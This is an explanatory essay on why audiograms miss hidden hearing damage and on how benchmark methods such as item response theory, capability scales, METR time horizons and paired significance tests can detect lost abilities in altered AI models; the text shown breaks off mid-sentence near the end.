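The ear has redundant inner hair cells, far more than it needs to detect a tone in a quiet room. In *Effects of selective inner hair cell loss on auditory nerve fiber threshold*, Salvi and colleagues studied chinchillas missing up to 95% of these cells. They pushed a fine electrode through the hearing nerve and met few fibres that responded to sound, but they reported that those fibres were about as sensitive and as sharply tuned as normal.

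### The same animals in noise

The chinchillas did worse in background noise. In a steady hiss of 50 dB SPL, thresholds in animals missing 60 to 70% of their inner hair cells rose by 6 to 11 dB, about twice the rise in quiet. A narrow band of noise around 4,000 Hz raised thresholds by 10 to 15 dB even for tones between 250 and 2,000 Hz, far below the pitch of the noise. *Gap detection deficits in chinchillas* reports that animals with about 70% loss also had trouble noticing brief silences in a continuous sound.

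Averaging cannot explain why noise makes the deficit bigger. All the fibres at one place in the cochlea pick up the same background noise, so even a full set could not average it away. Salvi and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that the surviving fibres, although sensitive, fire less than normal when sounds are loud. The other is that the brain has increased its own amplification.

There is good evidence for that amplification. The researchers implanted electrodes at three points along the pathway from the ear and compared responses to sound before and after carboplatin. In animals with the largest losses, the hearing nerve's response fell by about 80%, but the midbrain's fell by only about 40%. In the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sound, responses grew by 20 to 30% after small and moderate losses. The increase developed over days to weeks. It seems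 to come partly from weaker inhibition, since a drug that blocks an inhibitory brain chemical greatly increased cortical responses in healthy chinchillas but not in those given carboplatin.

This kind of central compensation restores a signal's strength but not the information it has lost. Benjamin Auerbach, one of Salvi's co-authors, told Aging Well, a trade magazine, that the brain amplifies the noise along with the signal. That would be a problem in a noisy restaurant but not in a silent test booth.

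Results from other animals suggest that tests in noise can detect some large nerve losses but miss others. *Hidden hearing loss* (Liu, Stohl and Overath, 2024) cites mice in which a different drug destroyed 95% of the nerve cells serving the inner hair cells. Their thresholds in noise rose by about 20 dB, but their thresholds in quiet did not change, although the averaging formula would predict a rise of 13 dB. Budgerigars that had lost 40 to 70% of their nerve fibres, however, detected tones in noise as well as healthy birds did.

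### Damage that remains after hearing recovers

People often leave a loud concert with muffled hearing that clears by the next day. Doctors long assumed that the ear had recovered if its hearing thresholds had, and safety limits for workplace noise are based on that assumption.

Kujawa and Liberman (2009), in *Adding Insult to Injury*, exposed mice to noise that temporarily raised their hearing thresholds, then examined their cochleas after the thresholds had recovered. No hair cells had died, but the inner hair cells had permanently lost 40 to 50% of their synapses with the hearing nerve, according to a later summary by Viana, O'Malley and colleagues (2015), in *Cochlear neuropathy in human presbycusis*. The synapses disappeared within hours, and the nerve cells they had served died over the next one to two years.

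A small difference in loudness can decide whether noise destroys synapses in the inner ear. Liu and colleagues describe mice that heard noise at 91 dB SPL for two hours. Their hearing thresholds rose by up to 40 dB but recovered within two weeks, and they lost no synapses. Exposures between 93.5 and 100 dB also raised thresholds only temporarily, but they destroyed synapses. Someone who saw only the animals' later audiograms could not tell the two groups apart.

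Viana and colleagues give several reasons why researchers took so long to find this synaptopathy. In mice, the nerve's cell bodies, which are easy to count, outlive the synapses by a year or more. The nerve endings don't show up on ordinary microscope slides, so researchers need antibodies that bind to the synapse's proteins and make it glow. And hearing thresholds barely change when the loss of nerve fibres is diffuse. Schuknecht had shown this in the 1950s by cutting more than half of the hearing nerve in trained cats without measurably changing their audiograms.

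Redundancy explains some of that insensitivity, but the type of nerve fibre damaged may also matter. Fibres differ in how loud a sound has to be before they respond. Those that need louder sounds contribute nothing when a person listens for the faintest possible tone. They matter more in background noise, which keeps the sensitive fibres firing near their maximum, so that they can signal little else. Liberman (2017), in *Noise-induced and age-related hearing loss*, argues that synapse loss mostly affects the less sensitive fibres. If so, a test that measures only the hearing threshold does not test the damaged part of the nerve.

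That explanation may not apply to every species. Liu and colleagues report that the same kind of noise permanently destroys fibres of all types in one common strain of mice. In guinea pigs it seems to affect only one type, and the synapses later recover. The link between a fibre's type and its sensitivity was found in small mammals and does not hold in monkeys. So it is uncertain whether people lose the less sensitive fibres first.

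### Does synapse loss explain trouble hearing in noise?

Many people with normal audiograms struggle to follow speech in noisy places. Researchers call this hidden hearing loss, and since 2009 the leading explanation has been synaptopathy, the loss of synapses in the inner ear while hair cells survive. For this explanation to be right, synaptopathy must occur in humans and must cause the difficulty with listening in noise.

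The evidence that human ears lose synapses is fairly good. Viana and colleagues counted synapses in five ears from four people aged 54 to 89 with no record of ear disease. The hair cells were mostly intact. The youngest ear had 11.1 to 13.3 synapses per inner hair cell along most of the cochlea. The oldest had at most 7.6, and only 2 near the region that responds to 2,000 Hz. The sample is small, partly because the tissue decays quickly. The staining worked at least partly in all eight ears that the team obtained within about half a day of death, but in only one of the eleven that arrived later.

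*Primary Neural Degeneration in the Human Cochlea* (Wu, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to 20 people aged from newborn to 89. Noise seems to speed up the loss of nerve fibres. In *Human temporal bone studies*, ears with noise damage had 31% more nerve fibre loss at age 50 than other ears, after the researchers allowed for missing inner hair cells. The gap narrowed with age, presumably because ageing eventually destroys the same fibres in everyone.

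It is much harder to establish whether synapse loss causes trouble hearing in noise, because nobody can count the synapses of a living person. *Toward a Differential Diagnosis of Hidden Hearing Loss in Humans* (Liberman, Epstein and colleagues, 2016) instead compared students with different histories of noise exposure. Twenty-two, mostly musicians in training, were often exposed to loud sound, and the other 12 had avoided it or protected their ears. All 34 had normal thresholds from 250 to 8,000 Hz.

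The students listened to lists of 50 single words, so they couldn't use context to guess. In quiet, both groups recognized more than 96% of the words. The exposed group did significantly worse when the researchers added noise, or sped the words up and added echo. It also rated its ability to follow conversation in noisy places lower (77% versus 85%). Electrical recordings from the ear canal differed between the groups in the direction expected from synapse loss, but mainly because the hair cells' part of the response was larger rather than because the nerve's part was smaller.

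The result is suggestive but has several possible explanations. The two groups studied different subjects, and men made up two-thirds of one group and one-third of the other. The exposed students also had worse thresholds from 10,000 to 16,000 Hz, so they had probably damaged some hair cells as well.

Larger bodies of evidence give the theory less support. *Occupational Noise*, a review, cites a few studies that link greater noise exposure to poorer understanding of speech in noise, and more that found no link. *The impairment of speech perception in noise following pure tone hearing recovery* describes patients whose thresholds had returned to normal after a sudden hearing loss. They did worse than a comparison group when other voices came from the same direction as the speech they were trying to follow, but no worse in plain noise. This is weak evidence against the theory, because nobody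 knows whether the patients had lost synapses.

Negative results are hard to interpret. Canadian Audiologist's *Tinnitus with a Normal Audiogram* (2020) points out that people remember their past noise exposure poorly, and that it is hard to find adults with enough exposure to lose synapses but not hair cells. The effect may also be small. By the averaging formula, losing half the synapses would make a difference of about 3 dB, which researchers could easily miss among people who differ in attention, vocabulary and much else. Humans may also be less vulnerable to noise than the animals in these experiments. Trevino and colleagues note that noise harms chinchillas much more easily than it harms people or monkeys.

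Liu and colleagues wrote in a 2024 review that the exact physiological causes of hidden hearing loss in humans remain unknown. In an April 2026 review, Cortada and colleagues see substantial evidence that synapses can disappear before hair cells do, but consider it unclear how much this loss causes hearing problems and how much it results from other faults. Synaptopathy very likely occurs in humans, but it is still a plausible, unproven explanation for why people with normal audiograms struggle to hear in a crowded room.

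### When neighbouring cells detect the tone

Carboplatin leaves some inner hair cells alive at nearly every point along a chinchilla's cochlea. Other kinds of damage leave a whole stretch with no working inner hair cells or nerve fibres, which audiologists call a dead region. The audiogram usually shows a threshold at 3,000 Hz even when the place for that pitch is in a dead region.

The audiogram can miss a dead region because a tone shakes the basilar membrane most at one place and less at neighbouring places. If the tone is strong enough, healthy cells next to the dead region respond and the patient presses the button. This is called off-frequency listening. It resembles the problem of the wrong ear responding, except that the cells that respond are in the same cochlea, a millimetre or so away.

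Low-pitched dead regions are particularly easy to miss. Vibration enters the cochlea at the high-pitched end and travels towards the low-pitched end, so a low tone shakes many high-pitched places on its way. A high tone dies out soon after passing its own place.

The threshold-equalizing noise (TEN) test detects the substitution. The tester plays tones through a noise whose strength is adjusted at each pitch so that a person with normal hearing needs about the same tone level at every pitch. If the noise is at 70 dB, that person can just hear tones at about 70 dB.

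Suppose two patients both have a threshold of 60 dB at 3,000 Hz. The first has damaged but working cells at the right place. The second has none there and relies on cells at the place for 2,000 Hz, where the 3,000 Hz tone is 25 dB weaker. Those cells have a threshold of 35 dB for their own pitch, so the tone has to reach 60 dB before they respond. The tester then turns on the noise:

| | Working cells at 3,000 Hz | Dead region at 3,000 Hz |
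|---|---|---|
| Threshold in quiet (dB) | 60 | 60 |
| Threshold in 70 dB noise (dB) | about 70 | about 95 |

The noise reaches the second patient's 2,000 Hz place at full strength, but the tone still arrives 25 dB weaker, so it has to be about 95 dB for the patient to hear it over the noise. By the usual rule, audiologists diagnose a dead region if the threshold in noise is at least 10 dB above both the noise level and the threshold in quiet. The second patient meets both conditions. The rule isn't perfect, because a patient whose nerve carries sound badly may also need a stronger tone in noise, even with working cells at the right place.

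It is unclear how often dead regions occur in people with normal audiograms. Canadian Audiologist describes a team that tested 11 people with normal audiograms and tinnitus, a ringing or buzzing with no outside source. Using the TEN test and a pitch-matching task, the team found signs of dead regions in eight of them. A later TEN study of 33 people with tinnitus found none. Eleven people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the results may differ as much because of the studies' methods as because of the patients' ears.

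### Pitches the test leaves out

The audiogram also misses some damage because the standard test stops at 8,000 Hz, well below the highest pitches a young ear can hear.

Much of the damage is outside the range that the standard audiogram tests. Liu and colleagues report that older people lose inner hair cells mostly above 8,000 Hz, and outer hair cells mostly above 8,000 and below 200 Hz. The standard test frequencies fall almost exactly between those two limits. The music students in Liberman's study show the same problem at an earlier age. Their thresholds were raised only above the standard range, reaching about 20 dB HL at 16,000 Hz.

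Extended high-frequency audiometry tests hearing above 8,000 Hz, using the ordinary procedure with headphones that can reproduce those pitches. It could give an early warning of noise damage, but it doesn't directly measure damage to synapses, and poor results don't reliably accompany symptoms. Canadian Audiologist cites several studies that found raised thresholds in this range in people with tinnitus and normal audiograms, but adds that many others with tinnitus have normal hearing there.

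The audiogram can also miss damage within the standard range, between the frequencies it tests. One team recruited 106 people with tinnitus and normal audiograms, estimated the pitch of each person's tinnitus, and tested their hearing around that pitch in steps of a twenty-fourth of an octave (an octave is a doubling of frequency). According to Canadian Audiologist, 52 of the 106 had a notch that the usual frequencies had missed. Some of those notches may be due to chance, since each extra frequency tested is another chance of a spurious notch, but it is unlikely that half of them are.

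### Choosing a test for each blind spot

The audiogram misses damage for at least five different reasons, and each one calls for a different change to the test.

| Mechanism | Why the audiogram misses the damage | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A small share of the cells is enough to detect a tone in quiet | Tones or speech in noise |
| Substitution by another route | Cells beside the dead region respond to a strong tone | Noise that masks the neighbouring cells |
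| Central compensation | The brain amplifies the weakened signal | Recordings taken before the signal reaches the amplifying stage |
| Testing only at threshold | The damaged fibres respond only to louder sounds | Listening tasks at everyday loudness |
| Untested range | The tester plays no tone at the damaged place | More frequencies, closer together or above 8,000 Hz |

The audiogram can miss damage in the same ear for more than one of these reasons. In a chinchilla treated with carboplatin, redundancy and compensation both hide the damage. An ear with synaptopathy may combine redundancy with damage that only louder sounds would reveal. An untested range is the easiest problem to fix, because the tester only has to play more tones. Compensation is the hardest for any test based on button presses, because the patient responds after the brain has amplified the signal.

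Adding noise to a hearing test is easy and helps detect damage from several of the mechanisms. Salvi and colleagues suggest testing tones in broadband noise, which an ordinary clinical audiometer can already do. Testing speech in noise is closer to what patients complain about. The tester plays words or sentences at a fixed level and either varies the noise level or keeps it constant and counts the errors. But Salvi told Aging Well in 2017 that clinics used such tests only occasionally.

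Speech tests also depend on much more than the inner ear. Axe observes in *The Effects of Hair-Cell Specific Dysfunction on Neural Coding* that two patients with similar audiograms can differ greatly in how well they understand speech. The difference could come from missing inner hair cells, lost synapses, or hair cell damage above 8,000 Hz, but also from poor attention or listening in a second language. A low score on a speech test in noise gives an audiologist good reason to believe the patient's complaint, but it doesn't show which of these is the cause.

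## Can a model's abilities be charted like hearing thresholds?

An audiogram for a model would need a scale of difficulty in place of loudness and separate abilities in place of pitch. AI researchers have taken much of the mathematics for this from educational testing.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory gives every test-taker an ability and every question, or item, a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

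P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the ability and d is the difficulty. This is a logistic curve, with almost the same S shape as the psychometric curve for a listener and a tone. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, so a model's ability is also its threshold.

Suppose that quantization lowers a model's ability by 0.2. The effect on its score depends heavily on how hard the items are:

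| Success before the loss | Success after the loss | Information per item before the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 0.160 |
| 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.045 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.010 |

The probability of a correct answer falls by five percentage points for an item at the model's threshold, but by only one point for an item three units easier (third row). On a benchmark of 1,000 of the easier items, the model would answer about 10 fewer correctly, a change that a developer could put down to chance. On 1,000 items at the threshold, it would answer about 50 fewer correctly.

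The last column measures how much one answer narrows down the ability. With this curve it equals P(1 − P), which is largest at 50%. To estimate ability equally precisely, a tester needs about five and a half times as many items at 95.3% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Such a benchmark hides losses because each of those models' answers reveals little about ability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) makes a similar point about comparing systems: two that both score 99% may have different capabilities if the test discriminates poorly between high performers. Items that are far too hard have the same problem, since a model that already fails nearly all of them can't score much lower.

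### Choosing the next item

Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A common version of the theory therefore gives each item a slope s as well as a difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

The information in one answer is then s²P(1 − P). *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how an adaptive test uses this formula. The program estimates the model's ability, picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate, marks the answer, updates the estimate and repeats. A tester following the Hughson-Westlake procedure also chooses each tone based on the last response.

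For a model with an estimated ability of 1, four candidate items might look like this:

| Item | Difficulty | Slope | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.42 |

The program picks D, although the model will probably fail it. A right answer on such a steep item would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. C is at the model's threshold but nearly useless, because weak and strong models do about equally well on it.

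In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann and colleagues apply this method to language models. They first estimate each item's slope and difficulty from the answers of a group of models, then use those values to place a new model on the scale.

The method is efficient, but it can miss damage because it assumes that a damaged model finds the same items hard as the models used to estimate the items' slopes and difficulties. If pruning destroyed only a model's ability in organic chemistry, a test that measures one overall ability might never pick a chemistry item. If it did pick a few, the model would just look slightly weaker overall.

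### A profile of eighteen abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents the nearest thing to an audiogram for language models. It has 18 rubrics for rating what a test item demands, on scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unfamiliar an item is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without demanding more skill. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

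The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people who had also rated a sample of the items.

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items that demand no other ability at a higher level. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve, and take the level at which success is 50% as the model's ability. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of about 3,800 natural science items right, and its ability was 4.3. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times each, the percentage correct would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

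The profiles also help explain failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability. An average score doesn't show which items a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the demand ratings predict success on individual items, training a separate predictor for each of 15 models. On familiar kinds of task, the predictors separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which used the items' text, and gave more accurate probabilities. On new tasks and benchmarks, they did substantially better than the alternatives.

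A developer could test the reference copy and the altered copy on the same items and compare their profiles scale by scale. Zhou and colleagues instead compared different models. They found that scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, while models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. These findings are encouraging because damage, like changes in how developers build a model, may affect some scales more than others.

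The method needs a lot of test items, so *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to select small sets that take less compute to run.

### Task length as a scale of difficulty

METR, a research nonprofit, places all tasks on one scale, which is how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a person needs, and the model is usually much faster.

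METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each. A note from METR (2026) gives the curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β is the slope. This is the logistic formula again, with the logarithm of t as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the ability.

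Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives later values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
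| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |

The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a slope β of about 0.6. If a loss of ability lowered its success rate on a 12-hour task from 50% to 45%, like the loss of 0.2 in the earlier example, its horizon would fall to about 8.6 hours, which is well inside the interval for the undamaged model. But much of that interval comes from uncertainty about which tasks to include, and some of that uncertainty would cancel if the damaged and undamaged copies attempted the same tasks.

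The interval is so wide partly because METR's tasks had become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

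On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

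### Is human time a unit of difficulty?

A 20-decibel step is the same ratio of sound pressures for every listener and at every loudness. The basic form of item response theory has no such unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

Minutes look like a better unit, but equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing for a curved relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are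 tenfold increases. The same problem would distort measurements of damage. A small loss of ability could cut a horizon from 20 minutes to 5, while an equal loss in a stronger model would shorten a horizon of several hours by a much smaller proportion.

Human times are also noisy. METR's March note estimates that 80% of attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, or a factor of four if researchers had to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Comparisons between two copies of a model should be fairly robust too, since any error in a task's recorded length applies to both.

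Researchers disagree more deeply about whether time measures difficulty at all. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a confounder. Ten easy additions take longer than one and leave more room for a slip, but they demand no more skill at arithmetic. METR avoids this problem by using only tasks that nobody could split into independent pieces, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This rule doesn't address the objection in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that people and AI find different things hard. Models fail some simple spatial puzzles but quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

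Zhou's scales do not rely on timing, but they depend on written descriptions and examples of each level. Adding new models to the comparison does not change an item's rating, an advantage over ordinary item response theory. However, there is no physical standard for checking a rating of 4, whereas a technician can check an earphone against a sound-level meter.

### Do the scales overlap?

Abilities are harder to separate than pitches, because most questions need several at once.

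Zhou and colleagues found low or moderate correlations between most of their demand scales. Two correlations exceeded 0.8, both involving the scale for forming new concepts and abstractions. Their rule for choosing items reduces the overlap but allows ties, so a chemistry problem rated 4 for both natural science and logic stays in the natural-science chart. A copy of the model that had lost some logical ability but no science would therefore appear to have lost some science too. Off-frequency listening causes a similar problem when testing an ear with a dead region, although it hides a real loss instead of creating a false one.

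The closest equivalent to masking noise would be items that demand a lot on one scale and very little on the others. Zhou and colleagues think such items are possible but rare in existing benchmarks, and they recommend choosing items more selectively. Most of the benchmarks also require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so damage to those abilities could easily go unnoticed.

A single time horizon is more like one threshold at one pitch than a whole audiogram. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A developer could chart several horizons side by side, but the time a task takes people isn't a useful scale in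 every domain. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this time was only weakly related to models' success in understanding videos.

### Does success fall smoothly with difficulty?

Averaged over many items, it usually does. The individual items behave quite differently from tones.

A listener at threshold hears the same tone on about half the trials. Models are more consistent when they repeat a task. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed. That figure would have been only about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success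 depended only on how long the task takes people.

A model's S-curve mostly describes a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't. If the model's ability fell and its success rate at the threshold dropped from 50% to 45%, much of the drop would probably come from particular tasks that it used to pass and now fails. Repeating one task therefore provides less information than trying many different tasks, whereas an audiologist can find a threshold by playing one tone repeatedly.

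Models also fail some tasks that should be trivial. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) mentions AI that can solve a complex differential equation but might still rank 2.11 above 2.9. These lapses can have odd effects on a fitted curve. METR's March note describes an experiment that changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit the easy failures.

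A copy that makes more mistakes on easy tasks could end up with a longer 50% horizon than the original, which could hide the damage. Giving all models the same slope can reduce this effect, and in METR's comparison that version also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. It would also be sensible to check the success rate on the easiest tasks separately.

### What counts as normal?

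Models have no equivalent of the healthy young listeners whose hearing sets the audiogram's zero. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a time horizon more than twice as long, so a norm based on current models would be out of date within months. A badly damaged copy of a strong new model could still outperform an intact older one.

In ordinary item response theory, a model's estimated abilities depend on which models are in the pool. Zhou's ability scores don't, since each is calculated from one model's answers alone. Even so, a score of 4.3 in natural science can't show whether a model has lost anything. The shape of a profile isn't much help either. In a hearing test, a notch at 4,000 Hz at least suggests noise damage, but a model with strong mathematics and weak social reasoning may have been trained that way. The model therefore has to be compared with the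 reference copy, in place of the norm used in hearing tests.

### Do the tests measure what they name?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A decibel threshold has fairly high construct validity, at least as a measure of detecting tones, but it is more doubtful that a test of "logical reasoning" measures logical reasoning.

Zhou's scales draw heavily on categories from human psychology. Olawale Salaudeen, who co-organized the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the traits behind AI behaviour are very different from human ones. In an exercise at the workshop, participants showed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for AI, or on whether it is a core property of these systems.

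The best reply is that Zhou's ratings predict performance on tasks the predictors were not trained on. Burden argues that evaluators should care most about whether a measure predicts future performance. The rubrics also expose weak tests, since many benchmarks demanded abilities other than those their designers named or covered too narrow a range of difficulty. These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something useful about the items, but weaker evidence that a model has a distinct ability matching each scale's name.

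Time horizons raise a similar doubt. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own model without converting them into minutes, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore measure general skill at software tasks well, even if labeling it in hours of human work is somewhat misleading.

That skill may not carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, while work inside a company is messier. The comparison also depends on extrapolations rather than direct measurements by METR. Still, a gap that large makes an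 unchanged horizon poor evidence that an altered model will do real work as well as it did before.

These objections matter less for detecting damage than for identifying which ability was damaged. If an altered copy does clearly worse than its reference on the same items under the same conditions, it has lost something, even if "logical reasoning" is the wrong name for what those items test. But a developer needs to know which ability was lost in order to repair it or to warn customers which tasks they shouldn't use the new version for.

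## How small a loss can repeated testing detect?

A developer who has kept the reference copy can give it and the altered copy the same questions. Clinicians make a similar comparison for people whose hearing is at risk, measuring their thresholds before the risk begins and then watching for changes. The person's hearing need not be typical, but the clinician has to decide how large a change is too large to be explained by chance.

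### Comparing people with their own baselines

American employers have to test the hearing of anyone exposed to an average of 85 decibels or more over an eight-hour day. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, they normally have to give a baseline test within six months of the first exposure, after the worker has spent at least 14 hours away from workplace noise. They must then retest at least once a year. A "standard threshold shift" is an average change of 10 decibels or more from the baseline at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz in either ear.

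Suppose a worker's thresholds at those frequencies go from 5, 10 and 10 dB to 10, 20 and 25 dB. The changes are 5, 10 and 15 dB, which average 10 dB, so the worker has a standard threshold shift.

Averaging the results at three frequencies makes false alarms rarer. If differences between repeat tests have the usual standard deviation of 6 dB at each frequency, and the errors are independent, the average difference has a standard deviation of about 3.5 dB. Chance alone would then produce an apparent loss of 10 dB or more in about one ear in 500, compared with one in 20 at a single frequency. The true rate would be higher because a badly placed earphone can affect all three frequencies at once. The rule lets the employer repeat the test within 30 days and use the new result instead.

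Two other details of the rule would be useful to AI developers. Before each day's testing, the tester checks the equipment on a person whose hearing is known to be stable. A developer can do the same by rerunning the reference copy on the current software instead of relying on its old score. The employer keeps the original baseline until a professional judges that a shift has persisted or that the worker's hearing has clearly improved. A developer who compares each version of a model only with the previous one could miss a 3-point decline made up of ten successive 0.3-point losses, each too small to detect.

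Cancer doctors use stricter monitoring with cisplatin, a drug that damages the high-pitched end of the cochlea first. ASHA's *Audiologic Management of Individuals Receiving Cochleotoxic Drug Therapy* (1993) counts any of the following as a significant change from baseline, provided a repeat test confirms it:

- a loss of 20 dB or more at one frequency
- a loss of 10 dB or more at two adjacent frequencies
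- no response at three consecutive frequencies where the patient used to respond

The second criterion requires a smaller shift at each frequency because chance rarely shifts two neighbouring thresholds together. ASHA chose its criteria, which are still in use, to catch most real damage, preferring an occasional false alarm to a delay in detection. *Ototoxicity Associated with Antineoplastic Agents in the Pediatric Population*, a recent review, reports that testing the highest octave a patient can hear in sixth-octave steps catches over 90% of the first shifts.

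*Evaluation of Audiometric Threshold Shift Criteria for Ototoxicity Monitoring* (Konrad-Martin, James and colleagues, 2010) compared several criteria for detecting hearing loss. The study tested 78 ears of patients on cisplatin and 53 ears of hospital patients on antibiotics that do not harm hearing. By the final test, thresholds had worsened by 10.5 dB on average in the first group and had not changed in the second. With false alarms held near 5%, the best criterion was a loss of at least 10 dB at two or more adjacent frequencies, tested in sixth-octave steps. At an early test, when a warning would have been most useful, the two groups hardly differed.

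Detecting a shift can lead to a hard decision, because reducing the drug to protect hearing may also reduce the chance of a cure. Mehta, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Ototoxicity Using Serial Mobile Audiometry, Otoacoustic Emissions Testing*, monitored 23 patients on platinum-based drugs and found that 18 met ASHA's criteria for a shift by the end of treatment. Doctors left cisplatin out of the last cycle for seven patients because of hearing loss or tinnitus.

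### Counting only the answers that change

Suppose that a developer gives N questions to both copies of a model. Let b be the number that only the reference copy gets right, and c the number that only the altered copy gets right. Questions that both copies get right, or both get wrong, add the same amount to each score and cancel out:

loss = (b − c) / N

The remaining b + c questions are the flips. If the altered copy has lost nothing overall, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The developer can therefore calculate how likely b + c tosses are to give b or more heads. This is a one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues adapted it to language models in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026).

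The precision of the measured loss also depends only on the flips. Each question contributes 1 if only the reference copy is right, −1 if only the altered copy is right, and 0 otherwise. If there is no real loss, the contributions average zero and their variance is the average of their squares. The square is 1 for a flip and 0 for anything else, so the variance is just the flip rate f, and

standard error of the loss = √(f / N)

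In one case, Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. While a model writes, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, to avoid recalculating them. The researchers stored this cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16, left the weights unchanged, and ran both set-ups on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The score fell by 0.79 points, from 42.43% to 41.65% (the last digits differ because of rounding), and 9.03% of the answers flipped.

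That is about 2,283 flips, roughly 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 59,000 tries. The formula gives a standard error of 0.19 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors.

Someone who saw only the two overall scores would have to treat the runs as independent. The variance of each score is then γ(1 − γ)/N, where γ is the share of right answers, and the two variances add. The standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, so the same drop is only 1.8 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 28 tries. Independent runs would need more than five times as many questions to match the precision of the paired test.

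The formula also gives a rough answer to how small a loss a test can detect. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real loss. The loss then has to be about two and a half standard errors:

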